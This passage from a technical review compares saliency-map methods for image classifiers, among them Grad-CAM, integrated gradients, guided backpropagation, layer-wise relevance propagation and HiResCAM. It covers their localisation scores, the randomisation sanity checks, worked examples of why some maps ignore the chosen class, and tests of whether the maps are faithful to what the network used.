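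This agrees with the flat gradient of networks that end in average pooling and with the chance-level score on ResNet18. On VGG11, the max-pooling layer after the last convolutional layer turns the gradient into a checkerboard pattern with only slightly more weight in the right quarter.

The contrastive version of excitation backpropagation lost only a little accuracy at GoogLeNet's last layer, mainly because of the coarse grid. Its results were similar at the two finer layers, so its strong pointing scores do not depend on one particular layer.

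Layer-wise relevance propagation is similarly stable when it passes on only positive contributions in the convolutional layers, which is essentially the rule of excitation backpropagation. In the 2023 comparison, this version scored well at every depth, including at the pixels. Rao and colleagues also varied a parameter $\gamma$ that gives positive contributions extra weight. Localisation was poor when $\gamma$ was 0.01 or below, particularly at the pixels, but good at every depth when $\gamma$ was 0.1 or more.

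Their explanation is that the last layer already separates positive from negative evidence well, and a rule that suppresses negative contributions preserves those signs as it propagates back to the pixels. The location shown in the pixel map then comes largely from the last layer. This makes the map a good localiser, but it omits the negative contributions within the network, so a high score at the pixels is weak evidence that the map describes the earlier layers correctly.

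### Blurring the pixel maps

The pixel maps of integrated gradients contain more information about location than their near-chance scores suggest. Rao and colleagues blurred them with a Gaussian window $K$ pixels wide and a standard deviation of $K/4$. On VGG11, localisation improved as the window grew, and at $K = 257$ the blurred pixel maps beat Grad-CAM at the last layer.

Blurring works because neighbouring positive and negative values cancel. Suppose neighbouring pixels alternate between +3 and −2 in the correct quarter, and between +2 and −3 in the other three. The grid score counts only positive values, so it is 3/(3 + 2 + 2 + 2) = 0.33, slightly above the chance level of 0.25. Averaging each pair of neighbours gives +0.5 in the correct quarter and −0.5 elsewhere, which raises the score to 1. Gradient saliency could not benefit in this way, because it takes magnitudes, which removes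 the signs before any blurring.

Rao and colleagues relate the effect to the receptive field. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the input-times-gradient values of all pixels sum to the class score. If each location in the last feature maps depends mainly on a small patch of the image, the sum over that patch approximates the location's contribution to the score. A CAM cell also represents a location's contribution to the score, but it is computed from the last feature maps instead of the input pixels.

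If this is right, blurred pixel maps should succeed and fail on the same grids as Grad-CAM. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's scores at the pixels and Grad-CAM's at the last layer. A correlation of 1 would mean both methods rank the grids in the same order.

| Pixel method and network | No blur | $K=17$ | $K=65$ | $K=129$ | $K=257$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, VGG11 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
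| Integrated gradients, ResNet18 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Input-times-gradient, VGG11 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Input-times-gradient, ResNet18 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

For integrated gradients, the correlation more than doubles on both networks. The 2023 paper reports a similar rise on VGG19, from 0.30 to 0.78. These are correlations between scores, so they don't show that the heatmaps match pixel by pixel. However, the blurred maps also looked like Grad-CAM's, even on grids where Grad-CAM did badly.

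Blurring removes the fine detail that distinguishes a pixel map. At $K = 129$ the blur's standard deviation is about 32 pixels, or two cells of VGG11's last grid, and the blurred maps looked somewhat coarser than Grad-CAM's. This loss of detail hardly affects the grid test score, because each quarter is 224 pixels wide. The test may even give higher scores to maps that are blurred too much, since the score on VGG11 kept rising up to $K = 257$ although the correlation with Grad-CAM had started to fall. Testing the maps against a box or an outline would be harder, and in Choe and colleagues' comparison with outlined objects, blurred integrated gradients scored below CAM.

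Blurring also localised better than SmoothGrad, except for input-times-gradient on ResNet18. Rao and colleagues tried SmoothGrad noise levels from 1% to 30% and used the best one, a search that Choe and colleagues had not listed. However, Rao and colleagues used only 15 noisy copies per image, whereas the gains levelled off at 50 in the original SmoothGrad paper.

### Batch normalisation and the missing constants

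Blurring input-times-gradient maps improved localisation on VGG11 but not on ResNet18. Rao and colleagues suspected that the difference was due to batch normalisation, which ResNet18 has and VGG11 lacks. They repeated the test on a VGG11 with batch normalisation, and larger blurring windows again brought no systematic improvement.

Their explanation is that batch normalisation centres a unit's values around zero, which makes roughly half of them negative and so reverses whether they count for or against the class. Suppose a unit's activation is usually 5 but is 4 for a particular photograph. With a weight of 2, it contributes 8 to the class score. After centring, the value is −1 and contributes −2, and a constant of 10 makes up the difference. Input-times-gradient at this layer includes the −2 but leaves out the 10.

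The experiment is good evidence that batch normalisation is responsible, but weaker evidence that arbitrary signs are the reason. In the standard versions of these networks, a ReLU follows the normalisation and removes the negative values before the next convolution. The missing constants may be the more general problem.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that the score of a ReLU network splits exactly into two sums:

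$$S_c(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial b_j}.$$

The $b_j$ are the network's constant terms (biases), including those that batch normalisation introduces. Input-times-gradient contains only the first sum. The part it omits may be substantial, because Srinivas and Fleuret observed that the constants from batch normalisation are often much larger than the ordinary biases. Integrated gradients are less affected, because their completeness holds whatever constants the network contains. That would explain why blurring them also worked on ResNet18.

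One remedy is to build the network so that it adds no constants. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) do this in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* by removing biases and adapting the normalisation layers. Multiplying the input by the network's effective weights for that image then gives the whole score. They report accuracy similar to that of conventional networks.

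Srinivas and Fleuret's remedy, FullGrad, adds the second sum to the heatmap. A convolutional filter applies its bias at every position, so the product of bias and gradient forms a grid that can be enlarged to the size of the image. FullGrad takes the magnitude of each grid, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and adds all of them to the input-times-gradient map. Judged by eye, the sum was sharper and more tightly confined to the object than other maps, although each layer's grid outlined the object poorly on its own. Srinivas and Fleuret tested FullGrad by removing pixels and by retraining networks, neither of which measures localisation. Because each grid is rescaled, the final map no longer adds up to the score, although the original terms do.

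### Combining several layers

A last-layer map is coarse and a pixel map is noisy, so several methods combine layers. Rebuffi and colleagues compared ways of turning the gradients and activations in each cell into one number. Let $g$ be the vector of gradients in a cell, with one entry for each feature map, and $f$ the vector of activations. Their method, NormGrad, multiplies the norms of the two vectors, $\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert f\rVert$. A selective version takes the norm of the vector of positive products $g_k f_k$.

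For a cell with gradients of 3 and −4 and activations of 2 and 1, gradient saliency is 4, input-times-gradient is 2, NormGrad is 11.2 and selective NormGrad is 6. NormGrad's value is large because it includes evidence both for and against the class. In a network with global average pooling, the gradient norm $\lVert g\rVert$ is the same in every cell of the last layer, so NormGrad's maps at that layer differ between classes only in scale.

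Rebuffi and colleagues found that, for several of the methods they tested, a weighted average of the maps from all layers consistently gave better weak localisation than the best single layer. Their own method, NormGrad, is no more accurate than Grad-CAM at pointing to objects. *CAMERAS* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) lists 84.6% for NormGrad on VOC07 with ResNet50, nearly six points below Grad-CAM.

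LayerCAM, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, multiplies each activation by its own gradient if that gradient is positive, then sums the products across the feature maps. They combine maps from several layers, taking the object's rough position from deep layers and the detail from shallow ones. In the grid test, LayerCAM was the only CAM method that did not improve as its maps were read closer to the last layer. At the input pixels, its maps were still weak and noisy.

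*Region-CAM* (Cai and Abhayaratne, 2025) adds up the positive gradients over the feature maps of each layer, then over several layers, without multiplying them by the activations. It uses the activations in a separate step, which groups positions with similar features into ten clusters and replaces each position's value with its cluster's average. Repeating this step from deep to shallow layers spreads high values over regions that look alike.

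The first two columns below give localisation accuracy on the ImageNet validation set with VGG16, in percent. The last column gives top-1 accuracy averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

| Method | Top-1 | Top-5 | Top-1, mean over thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 43.6 | 54.0 | 26.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 45.4 | 56.4 | 28.9 |
| LayerCAM | 47.2 | 58.7 | 27.3 |
| Region-CAM without clustering | 43.1 | 53.7 | – |
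| Region-CAM | 51.7 | 64.3 | 35.5 |

LayerCAM beats Grad-CAM by 3.6 points at a good threshold but by only 0.7 on average, so its benefit depends on choosing the threshold well. Region-CAM's lead is more robust, but its summed gradients alone do slightly worse than Grad-CAM, and clustering adds 8.6 points. Like the colour models that Simonyan and colleagues fitted to their saliency maps in 2013, the clusters supply an outline that the class evidence lacks.

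Cai and Abhayaratne suggest that VGG16's max pooling makes its gradients noisy, which agrees with Muzellec and colleagues' measurements. Using a ResNet38 on the VOC 2012 training images, Cai and Abhayaratne measured the IoU between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. The summed gradients reached 54.1% before clustering and 60.1% after it, compared with 46.5% for CAM. Gradients from several layers can therefore outline objects better than a last-layer CAM if the network suits them.

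### A finer grid at the last layer

CAMERAS gets more detail from the last layer by enlarging the photograph, instead of using earlier layers. Jalwana and colleagues feed the network copies of increasing size, from 224 to about 1,000 pixels wide, and discard any copy that changes the prediction. For each remaining copy, they take the last layer's activations and gradients and stretch both to the size of the original image. They average the activations and gradients separately over the copies, multiply the two averages position by position, and add up the products over the feature maps. In ResNet50, the last layer's grid is about 32 by 32 cells for the largest copy, compared with 7 by 7 for the smallest.

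The pointing accuracies, in percent, were (all images / difficult subset):

| Dataset and network | Grad-CAM | CAMERAS |
|---|---|---|
| VOC07, VGG16 | 86.6 / 74.0 | 86.2 / 76.2 |
| VOC07, ResNet50 | 90.4 / 82.3 | 94.2 / 88.8 |
| COCO, VGG16 | 54.2 / 49.0 | 55.4 / 50.7 |
| COCO, ResNet50 | 57.3 / 52.3 | 69.9 / 66.4 |

Jalwana and colleagues argue that Grad-CAM loses information by averaging the gradient over positions, and that CAMERAS recovers it. This cannot be the main reason for the gain on ResNet50, because its last-layer gradient is almost the same at every position, however much the image is enlarged. The gain must come from the activations, which the enlarged copies of the image sample more finely. On VGG16 the gradient varies between positions, yet the gains are small and Grad-CAM stays slightly ahead on VOC07 as a whole. VGG16 also starts from a finer grid of 14 by 14 cells, so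 it has less to gain from enlargement. Grad-CAM was run without the enlarged copies, so it is unclear how much of the 12.6-point gain on COCO it would have achieved with them.

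## Do the maps respond to the chosen class and to what the network has learned?

For the photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer, guided backpropagation's map barely changes with the chosen class, while Grad-CAM's map moves from one animal to the other. Later tests suggest that this result is typical. Guided backpropagation mainly shows which features the network detected in the photograph. Gradient saliency does change with the class, but seemingly more in its fine pattern than in its position.

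### Guessing the class from the map

To measure class discrimination, Selvaraju and colleagues took photographs containing exactly two kinds of object, computed maps for one kind, and asked 43 online workers which of the two each map depicted. They collected nine answers per map for 90 image-category pairs. Workers identified the class correctly in 44.44% of cases with guided backpropagation, 53.33% with deconvolution and 61.23% with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM.

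If the workers had to pick one of two classes, guessing would score 50%, so guided backpropagation gave them no useful information about the class. Guided Grad-CAM did better but was far from reliable. With only 90 pairs, each percentage has a standard error of roughly two to five points, depending on how often workers agreed about the same map. The 17-point gap between Guided Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation is thus less likely to be due to chance than the 9-point gap between deconvolution and guided backpropagation. The study did not include gradient saliency or Grad-CAM on its own.

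A box test can reward changes that make a map less specific to the class. Selvaraju and colleagues varied Grad-CAM's formula and measured top-1 localisation error on ImageNet, using one crop per photograph:

| Version of Grad-CAM | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 59.65 |
| Absolute gradients | 58.19 |
| Guided backpropagation's ReLU rule | 59.14 |
| No final ReLU | 74.98 |
| Deconvolution's ReLU rule | 83.95 |

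Taking absolute values of the gradients removes the distinction between evidence for and against the class. A detector of floppy ears might lower the score for "tiger cat", but it would still brighten the boxer in the "tiger cat" map. In a photograph of a cat alone, there is no boxer to brighten, and a feature that counts against "tiger cat", such as one typical of another breed, might even help the map cover more of the animal. Selvaraju and colleagues thought these maps looked slightly worse despite their lower error, and noted that the benchmark doesn't fully capture class discrimination because most ImageNet photographs contain only one class.

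The guided rule had a similar effect. The deconvolution rule made both the maps and the boxes worse, so losing class information doesn't always help. Confusion between classes could hardly explain the 15-point rise when the final ReLU is removed, since most of the photographs contain only one class. This is another reason to suspect the way the map is rescaled.

Selvaraju and colleagues also altered the photograph of the two animals imperceptibly, so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" one of about $10^{-16}$. Grad-CAM still placed the "tiger cat" map on the cat and the "boxer" map on the dog. They present this as robustness, but the maps also did not show that the network had stopped predicting either animal. Both readings fit how Grad-CAM works, because a class's probability can collapse when the score for "airliner" rises, and rescaling each map to its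 own maximum hides how weak the remaining evidence is.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

If a map reflects what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the weight test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down to the first layer, and compared the map with the original at each step. They also randomised single layers, leaving the others intact. The networks included an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, which they randomised in 17 stages.

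The label test used networks trained on small pictures of digits and clothes with shuffled labels. The networks reached over 95% accuracy on the training images by memorising them, but did no better than chance on new images. A map from such a network should differ from a map from a network trained on the correct labels.

Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM passed, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. The results for input-times-gradient and integrated gradients depended on the measure of similarity. In one example, guided backpropagation gave almost indistinguishable maps of a hand X-ray for a trained network and one with entirely random weights.

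The results are mixed because input-times-gradient multiplies the gradient by the photograph, which stays the same when the weights change. If one pixel has the value 0.9 and another 0.1, and both receive random gradients of similar size, the first product will usually be about nine times as large, but its sign will be random. The maps before and after randomisation therefore look alike when only their magnitudes are compared, and comparing signed values reveals the change.

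Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained network. They also show how a convolutional layer can produce edges by itself. Suppose a network applies one 3-by-3 filter $w$ across a grey image, passes the results through a ReLU and adds them up. If $a_{ij}$ is 1 where the unit at position $(i,j)$ is active and 0 elsewhere, the derivative of the output $\ell$ with respect to a pixel is

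$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{u,v\,\in\,\{-1,0,1\}} w_{uv}\,a_{i+u,\,j+v}.$$

In an even patch of sky, the nine units around a pixel are all active or all inactive, so every pixel has the same derivative. At the edge of a roof, only some are active, so the derivative changes. Even the true gradient therefore traces edges in this network, whatever the filter has learned. This is a reason not to treat an outline of the object as evidence that the network used its shape.

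### What the randomisation tests can establish

Part of the case against guided backpropagation rested on a bug in the code of Adebayo and colleagues, which kept the guided maps identical even after randomisation had reached the early layers. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed the bug. The X-ray example, in which every layer was random, may therefore exaggerate the problem. But the main result survived the correction, because randomising the last layer of VGG-16 still left the guided map unchanged.

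The choice of similarity measure is a more general problem. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two maps patch by patch. It multiplies one factor for the patches' average values by another for their patterns. Apart from a small constant above and below the line, the factor for the patterns of patches $A$ and $B$ is

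$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)}.$$

If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.5, this factor is about 0.5. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is nearly zero. A method that returned new random noise each time would therefore pass the weight test easily. Gradient maps are noisy, which may partly explain their good scores.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also suggests that noise partly explains why maps change when a network's weights are randomised. In its tests, every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to random weights, and the rank correlation for integrated gradients on an Inception network fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomised. One possible explanation is that random weights make the network's output less smooth and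 its gradients noisier. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that some measures in the original tests distinguished between maps that looked very similar.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map should stay partly the same when the network's upper layers are randomised. The network can be written as $g(\varphi(x))$, where $\varphi$ is the layers that keep their trained weights and $g$ is the randomised layers above them. If $\varphi$ doesn't respond to the surface of a lake, no choice of $g$ can make the output depend on it, so the lake should stay dark in the map. They randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer and found that maps from layer-wise relevance propagation still marked faces, the outline of a fish and a golf flag, while lake and grass stayed dark. In a ResNet-34, randomising one layer left many class scores similar to their old values, because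 the signal can bypass that layer through the connection that adds a block's input to its output.

In their comparison, guided backpropagation did worse than gradient saliency on the randomisation test but clearly better when they blurred parts of the photograph and checked whether the class probability changed in line with the map. They conclude that randomisation tests should not be used to rank methods. This objection is fair, because noise can make a bad method pass the test. But noise cannot make a good method fail. If a map stays the same when the last layer is randomised, it cannot separate one class from another, because that layer determines which features count towards which class.

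Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the images used in the sanity checks. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a random network may highlight it because there is nothing else to respond to. Similar maps before and after training would then be correct. ImageNet's large, centred objects could have the same effect.

They therefore built tasks in which the correct map for a trained network differs from a map of everything visible. In one, each image joined two photographs from different groups of classes, for example an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from the first group, so the network had to name the espresso wherever it appeared. After they trained a ResNet18 to about 77% accuracy, gradient saliency and guided backpropagation both highlighted the espresso. Maps from a random network, and from an ImageNet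 network not trained on this task, highlighted both halves.

The evidence consists of example images, which show that training can affect guided backpropagation but not that the method can separate two classes within one network. The trained ResNet18 never had to identify the baboon, so its features may have largely stopped responding to it. A map can depend on what the convolutional layers have learned to detect without depending on which class score it starts from.

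### Guided backpropagation as partial image recovery

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why guided backpropagation ignores the class. They start with an untrained network that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a layer that computes the class scores. A filter contributes to the guided map of a patch only if it responds positively to the patch and has a positive weight for the class. The map is a sum of these filters, which all point roughly towards the patch. With enough filters, their differences average out and leave a copy of the patch, whichever class is chosen.

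For example, take a patch of two pixels with values $(1, 0)$ and four active filters, $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$. Each filter gives a response of 1. The class weights below make the averaging exact:

| Class | Weights of the four filters | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat" | 1, 1, −2, −1 | (−1, −2) | (2, 0) |
| "Dog" | −1, −2, 1, 1 | (−1, 1) | (2, 0) |

The gradient uses all four weights, so it differs between the classes. Guided backpropagation drops the negative weights. The filters that remain are different for "cat" and "dog", but in both cases they sum to twice the original patch.

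Small filters make this averaging easier. Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of a thousand filters are enough to recover a 3-by-3 colour patch with an error below 0.1. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters reproduced a photograph of a tabby cat. A fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units produced noise, because each unit covered the whole photograph and averaging over inputs that large takes far more units.

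Deconvolution ignores whether a filter was active, so in this simple network it produces noise too. Max pooling changes this result because it sends the signal back to the position with the largest response, where the filter was usually active. This restores much of the information that deconvolution ignores, which is consistent with Springenberg and colleagues finding that deconvolution failed without the recorded positions.

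In a trained network, the map recovers only part of the photograph. The filters respond to edges and other learned patterns, so uniform backgrounds disappear from the map while the outline of an animal remains. Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers of VGG-16 and randomised the fully connected layers above them, and the guided map hardly changed. This fits the failures in the weight test and Yona and Greenfeld's espresso example. Training determines which parts of the photograph pass through the convolutional layers, but the layers that combine those parts into a class score have little effect on the map.

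To measure the effect of the class, Nie and colleagues picked two classes at random for each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs and computed the distance between the maps for those classes. The distance was much larger for gradient saliency than for guided backpropagation or deconvolution. But the same was true in an untrained VGG-16, whose class scores are meaningless. A large distance shows that the gradient depends on the weights of the chosen class, but not that the map highlights the right object.

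Their adversarial test has a similar weakness. After a tiny alteration made VGG-16 classify a panda as "busby", the gradient map changed greatly and the guided map stayed the same. But Smilkov and colleagues had found that gradients fluctuate strongly even under small alterations that leave the predicted class unchanged, so part of the change in the gradient map may have been unrelated to the new label.

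### Does gradient saliency move when the class changes?

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, viewed gradient saliency less favourably. They separated the two kinds of information that enter a backward pass: the choice of output unit, and what the forward pass recorded about the photograph (which ReLUs were active and where each pooling maximum was). They kept this record fixed in AlexNet and started the backward pass from the most active unit, another unit, or a random positive mixture of all units.

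For each method (deconvolution, one close to guided backpropagation, and gradient saliency), the pictures barely differed, particularly when the backward pass started deep in the network. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that the last two methods pick out any foreground object the network can recognise, and that choosing a different class unit doesn't make them highlight a different one.

Their result and that of Nie and colleagues seem to conflict, but they may describe different aspects of the map. If the specks on a cat move but all stay on the cat, the pixel-by-pixel distance between the two maps is large, yet a person would see the same animal in both. The grid test of Rao and colleagues supports this reading, since gradient saliency at the pixels placed little more than a quarter of its heat in the correct quarter of the grid. However, gradient saliency nearly matched CAM on GoogLeNet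 in Zhang and colleagues' difficult pointing test, where another class was always present, so how far the map moves with the class probably depends on the network.

### Why positive-only rules lose the class

Layer-wise relevance propagation with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ and plain excitation backpropagation both pass on only positive contributions. Sixt and colleagues show that this can make the maps for all classes identical, for a different reason than in guided backpropagation.

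Each backward step through a layer multiplies the signal by a matrix. Under a positive-only rule, no entry of this matrix is negative, and each column adds up to one because the layer shares out a fixed total. Suppose a photograph has one region with a cat and one with a dog, and that every layer uses the matrix

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.6\\ 0.2 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The signal for "cat" starts as $(1, 0)$ and the signal for "dog" as $(0, 1)$. They change as follows:

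| Layers passed | "Cat" signal | "Dog" signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.76, 0.24 | 0.72, 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.752, 0.248 | 0.744, 0.256 |

After three layers, about three quarters of the heat in each map is on the cat. Each layer mixes the two signals and shrinks the difference between them to a fifth of its previous size. The two signals in the last row are the columns of the combined matrix $Z^3$, and they are almost equal.

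In the limit, all columns point in the same direction, and the matrix has rank one. It then has the form $C = c\gamma^{\top}$, so for any starting signal $v$,

$$Cv = c\,(\gamma^{\top}v).$$

The term in brackets is a single number, so the chosen class can change the strength of the map $c$ but not its shape. Rescaling the map for display removes the difference in strength. Sixt and colleagues prove that products of non-negative matrices converge in this way even when the matrices differ from layer to layer, provided that the matrices approach a limit with no zero columns and no two columns at right angles to each other.

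Negative entries can prevent the convergence. A layer with the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns the two starting signals into $(1.5, -0.5)$ and $(-0.5, 1.5)$, which are further apart than before. DeepLIFT, a method that propagates differences from a reference image and lets positive and negative contributions mix, was the only modified form of backpropagation in the comparison that did not converge. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, it converged too.

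They tested the other methods on 200 ImageNet photographs by comparing the map for the true class with the map for a random one. For the converging methods, the structural similarity between the two maps was very close to 1, while for the rest it was between 0.4 and 0.8. Noise may partly explain the lower scores, but it cannot produce a score close to 1. Guided backpropagation was among the converging methods, although the rank-one proof doesn't cover it. It applies a ReLU to the backward signal, so its backward pass is not a product of fixed matrices.

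Fully connected layers mix information from the whole photograph, so convergence there removes positional differences between the classes. Convolutional layers mix only neighbouring positions, and convergence there is slower and more local. If VGG-16's fully connected layers use a rule with negative contributions and the layers below them use the positive-only rule, changing the class can therefore brighten or darken whole regions but cannot change the details within them. This agrees with Rao and colleagues' explanation that the location in such pixel maps comes largely from the last layer.

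Contrastive excitation backpropagation introduces negative values at the final layer, which explains why it separates classes well on GoogLeNet, where that layer is the only fully connected one. Sixt and colleagues warn that its maps would again become insensitive to the chosen class if the backward pass then went through more fully connected layers.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) proposes one explanation for both groups. It argues that guided backpropagation and positive-only rules both discard terms that point away from a layer's activations, so each layer brings the signal closer to those activations and finally to the photograph. Applying the modified rules to more layers of VGG-16 raised the cosine similarity between map and photograph, and raised it more in a random network than in a trained one.

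Their account differs from the rank-one argument on what should happen when weights are deleted instead of randomised. Random weights still point in all directions, so the averaging works, but deleting most of them leaves too few for it to work. Zheng and colleagues kept only 0.25% of the input units in a fully connected layer, and one row and one column of each convolutional filter. The maps had survived randomisation but lost much of their content after this deletion, so they do respond to some changes in the upper layers. This may not contradict Sixt and colleagues, because deleting that many weights could produce the kinds of column that their theorem excludes.

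Zheng and colleagues also tested Binder and colleagues' idea that the maps change little after randomisation because strongly active units keep dominating the output. They started the backward pass from either the strongest 10% or the weakest 10% of a layer's active units. When they started in the upper layers, both gave almost the same map as the full method, so strong activations cannot be the main reason the maps change little.

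### What a good box from a class-blind map shows

Guided backpropagation produced better boxes than Grad-CAM under two of Fong and Vedaldi's three threshold rules on ImageNet, even though Grad-CAM is far better at telling classes apart. On COCO, where photographs often contain several classes, Raatikainen and Rahtu found that Grad-CAM did better with both VGG16 and ResNet50. With VGG16, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the named class in 36.6% of cases, compared with 23.6% for guided backpropagation.

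A class-blind map marks whatever the network's features respond to most. If a photograph shows one large dog, most of those features lie on the dog, and a box drawn from the map will be good whichever class is chosen. Mahendran and Vedaldi used this to separate foreground from background in ImageNet photographs, combining such maps with GrabCut. They came close to the best results of the time with networks trained mostly on other ImageNet images. A good box from a class-blind map shows that the object dominates the picture, but not that the network used that region to tell a boxer from a tiger cat.

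## Does a map that covers the object show what the network used?

A heatmap can cover a whole duck even if the network recognised the bird mainly by the water around it. Whether the map explains the network's output depends on what its values measure. Gradient saliency measures sensitivity, which is how fast the class score changes when a pixel changes slightly. CAM measures contribution, at least for the cells of the last feature maps. A region's contribution is how much of the score is lost when the region is removed. The boxes and outlines that annotators draw record only whether a region belongs to the object.

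### One photograph, three different maps

Suppose a network computes its "duck" score from four patches of a photograph. Let $h$, $f$, $w$ and $r$ run from 0 to 1 and measure how clearly the patches show a duck's head, its feet, water and reeds. The score is

$$S = 4\min(2h,\,1) + 2w + 3r.$$

The head, feet and water are in full view and the riverbank is bare, so $h$, $f$ and $w$ are 1, $r$ is 0, and the score is 6. In the table, sensitivity is the size of the derivative, and contribution is how much the score drops when the patch's value is set to 0.

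| Patch | Value | Sensitivity | Contribution | On the duck? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| Feet | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Water | 1 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Bare bank | 0 | 3 | 0 | No |

Gradient saliency is brightest on the bare bank, because reeds there would raise the score. It is dark on the head, even though the head contributes most, because the head's term has levelled off at 4. The feet are part of the duck but aren't in the formula. A map of contributions marks the head and the water. If all patches are the same size, its IoU with the duck is one third. A map that marked the head and the feet would have an IoU of 1, but it wouldn't show that the network used the water.

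*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, defines a faithful map as one that identifies every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. Here, those regions are the head and the water. But a region's contribution depends on what replaces it. If a grey square covers the head but still gives $h = 0.5$, the score stays at 6, and the head seems to contribute nothing.

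### A second dog that cannot affect the score

Real networks have no such formula with one term per patch, so Rao and colleagues rewired trained networks so that some regions could not contribute to a given score. In their DiFull test, they joined four photographs into a grid, as in the grid pointing game, but passed each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gave each quarter its own classification head. The top left and bottom right quarters showed photographs of the same class. The score from the top left head cannot depend on the bottom right quarter, so any heat there in a map of that score is a mistake.

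Grad-CAM marked both quarters. To see why, suppose that one feature map responds to dogs and has a single cell for each quarter:

$$f = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0\\ 0 & 4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial f} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the four cells and multiplies the whole feature map by the result, 0.25. Both dogs get a value of 1, although only one affected the score. Multiplying each cell by its own gradient would give 4 to the top left dog and 0 to the other. Rao and colleagues found the same error in the other CAM methods they tested, except LayerCAM, which keeps a separate gradient for each cell.

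The gradient methods were almost perfect on DiFull, because the gradient is zero wherever there is no connection to the score. The test is easy enough that even gradient saliency and guided backpropagation passed, though on an ordinary grid their pixel maps put hardly more heat in the correct quarter than in the others. Rao and colleagues call a good DiFull score necessary but not sufficient, since the test does not measure where the heat falls within a quarter. They also warn that rewriting the network in an equivalent form could make layer-wise relevance propagation fail, by giving high relevance to pixels with no influence on the score.

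DiFull is unusual because it has separate heads. In an ordinary ResNet, global average pooling gives every position the same weight, so both dogs would raise the score and Grad-CAM would be right to mark both. The error matters for networks whose upper layers treat positions differently. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained such a network, similar to VGG but unable to use the lower part of the image. Most of the CAM methods they examined still gave positive values to that part.

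### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin's remedy is to multiply the gradient by the activation in each cell, without averaging the gradient first. Their method, HiResCAM, computes

$$H_c(x,y) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}\, f_k(x,y).$$

They prove that this map is exact when a single linear layer follows the last feature maps. Such a layer can have a different weight for every cell of every feature map, so the score is

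$$S_c = \sum_{x,y}\sum_k w_k^c(x,y)\, f_k(x,y) + b_c.$$

The derivative with respect to each activation is its weight, so the cells of $H_c$ are the terms of the outer sum and add up to the score minus the constant $b_c$. A cell is positive only if its activations raised the score overall.

Grad-CAM can even get the sign wrong in such a network. In the example with two dogs, suppose the weight is 1 at the top left and −0.5 at the bottom right. The score is 4 − 2 = 2, and HiResCAM gives the two dogs 4 and −2. The average weight is 0.125, so Grad-CAM gives each dog 0.5, including the one that lowered the score.

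In networks with global average pooling, such as a standard ResNet or GoogLeNet, HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer gives the same map as CAM and Grad-CAM, apart from scale and Grad-CAM's final ReLU. In networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give different maps, but the proof no longer applies. The gradient there describes only the effect of small changes, and the score may have levelled off, as it did for the duck's head. HiResCAM is input-times-gradient at the last convolutional layer, so it has that method's strengths and weaknesses. As with CAM, the guarantee covers cells of the feature maps, not the pixels beneath them.

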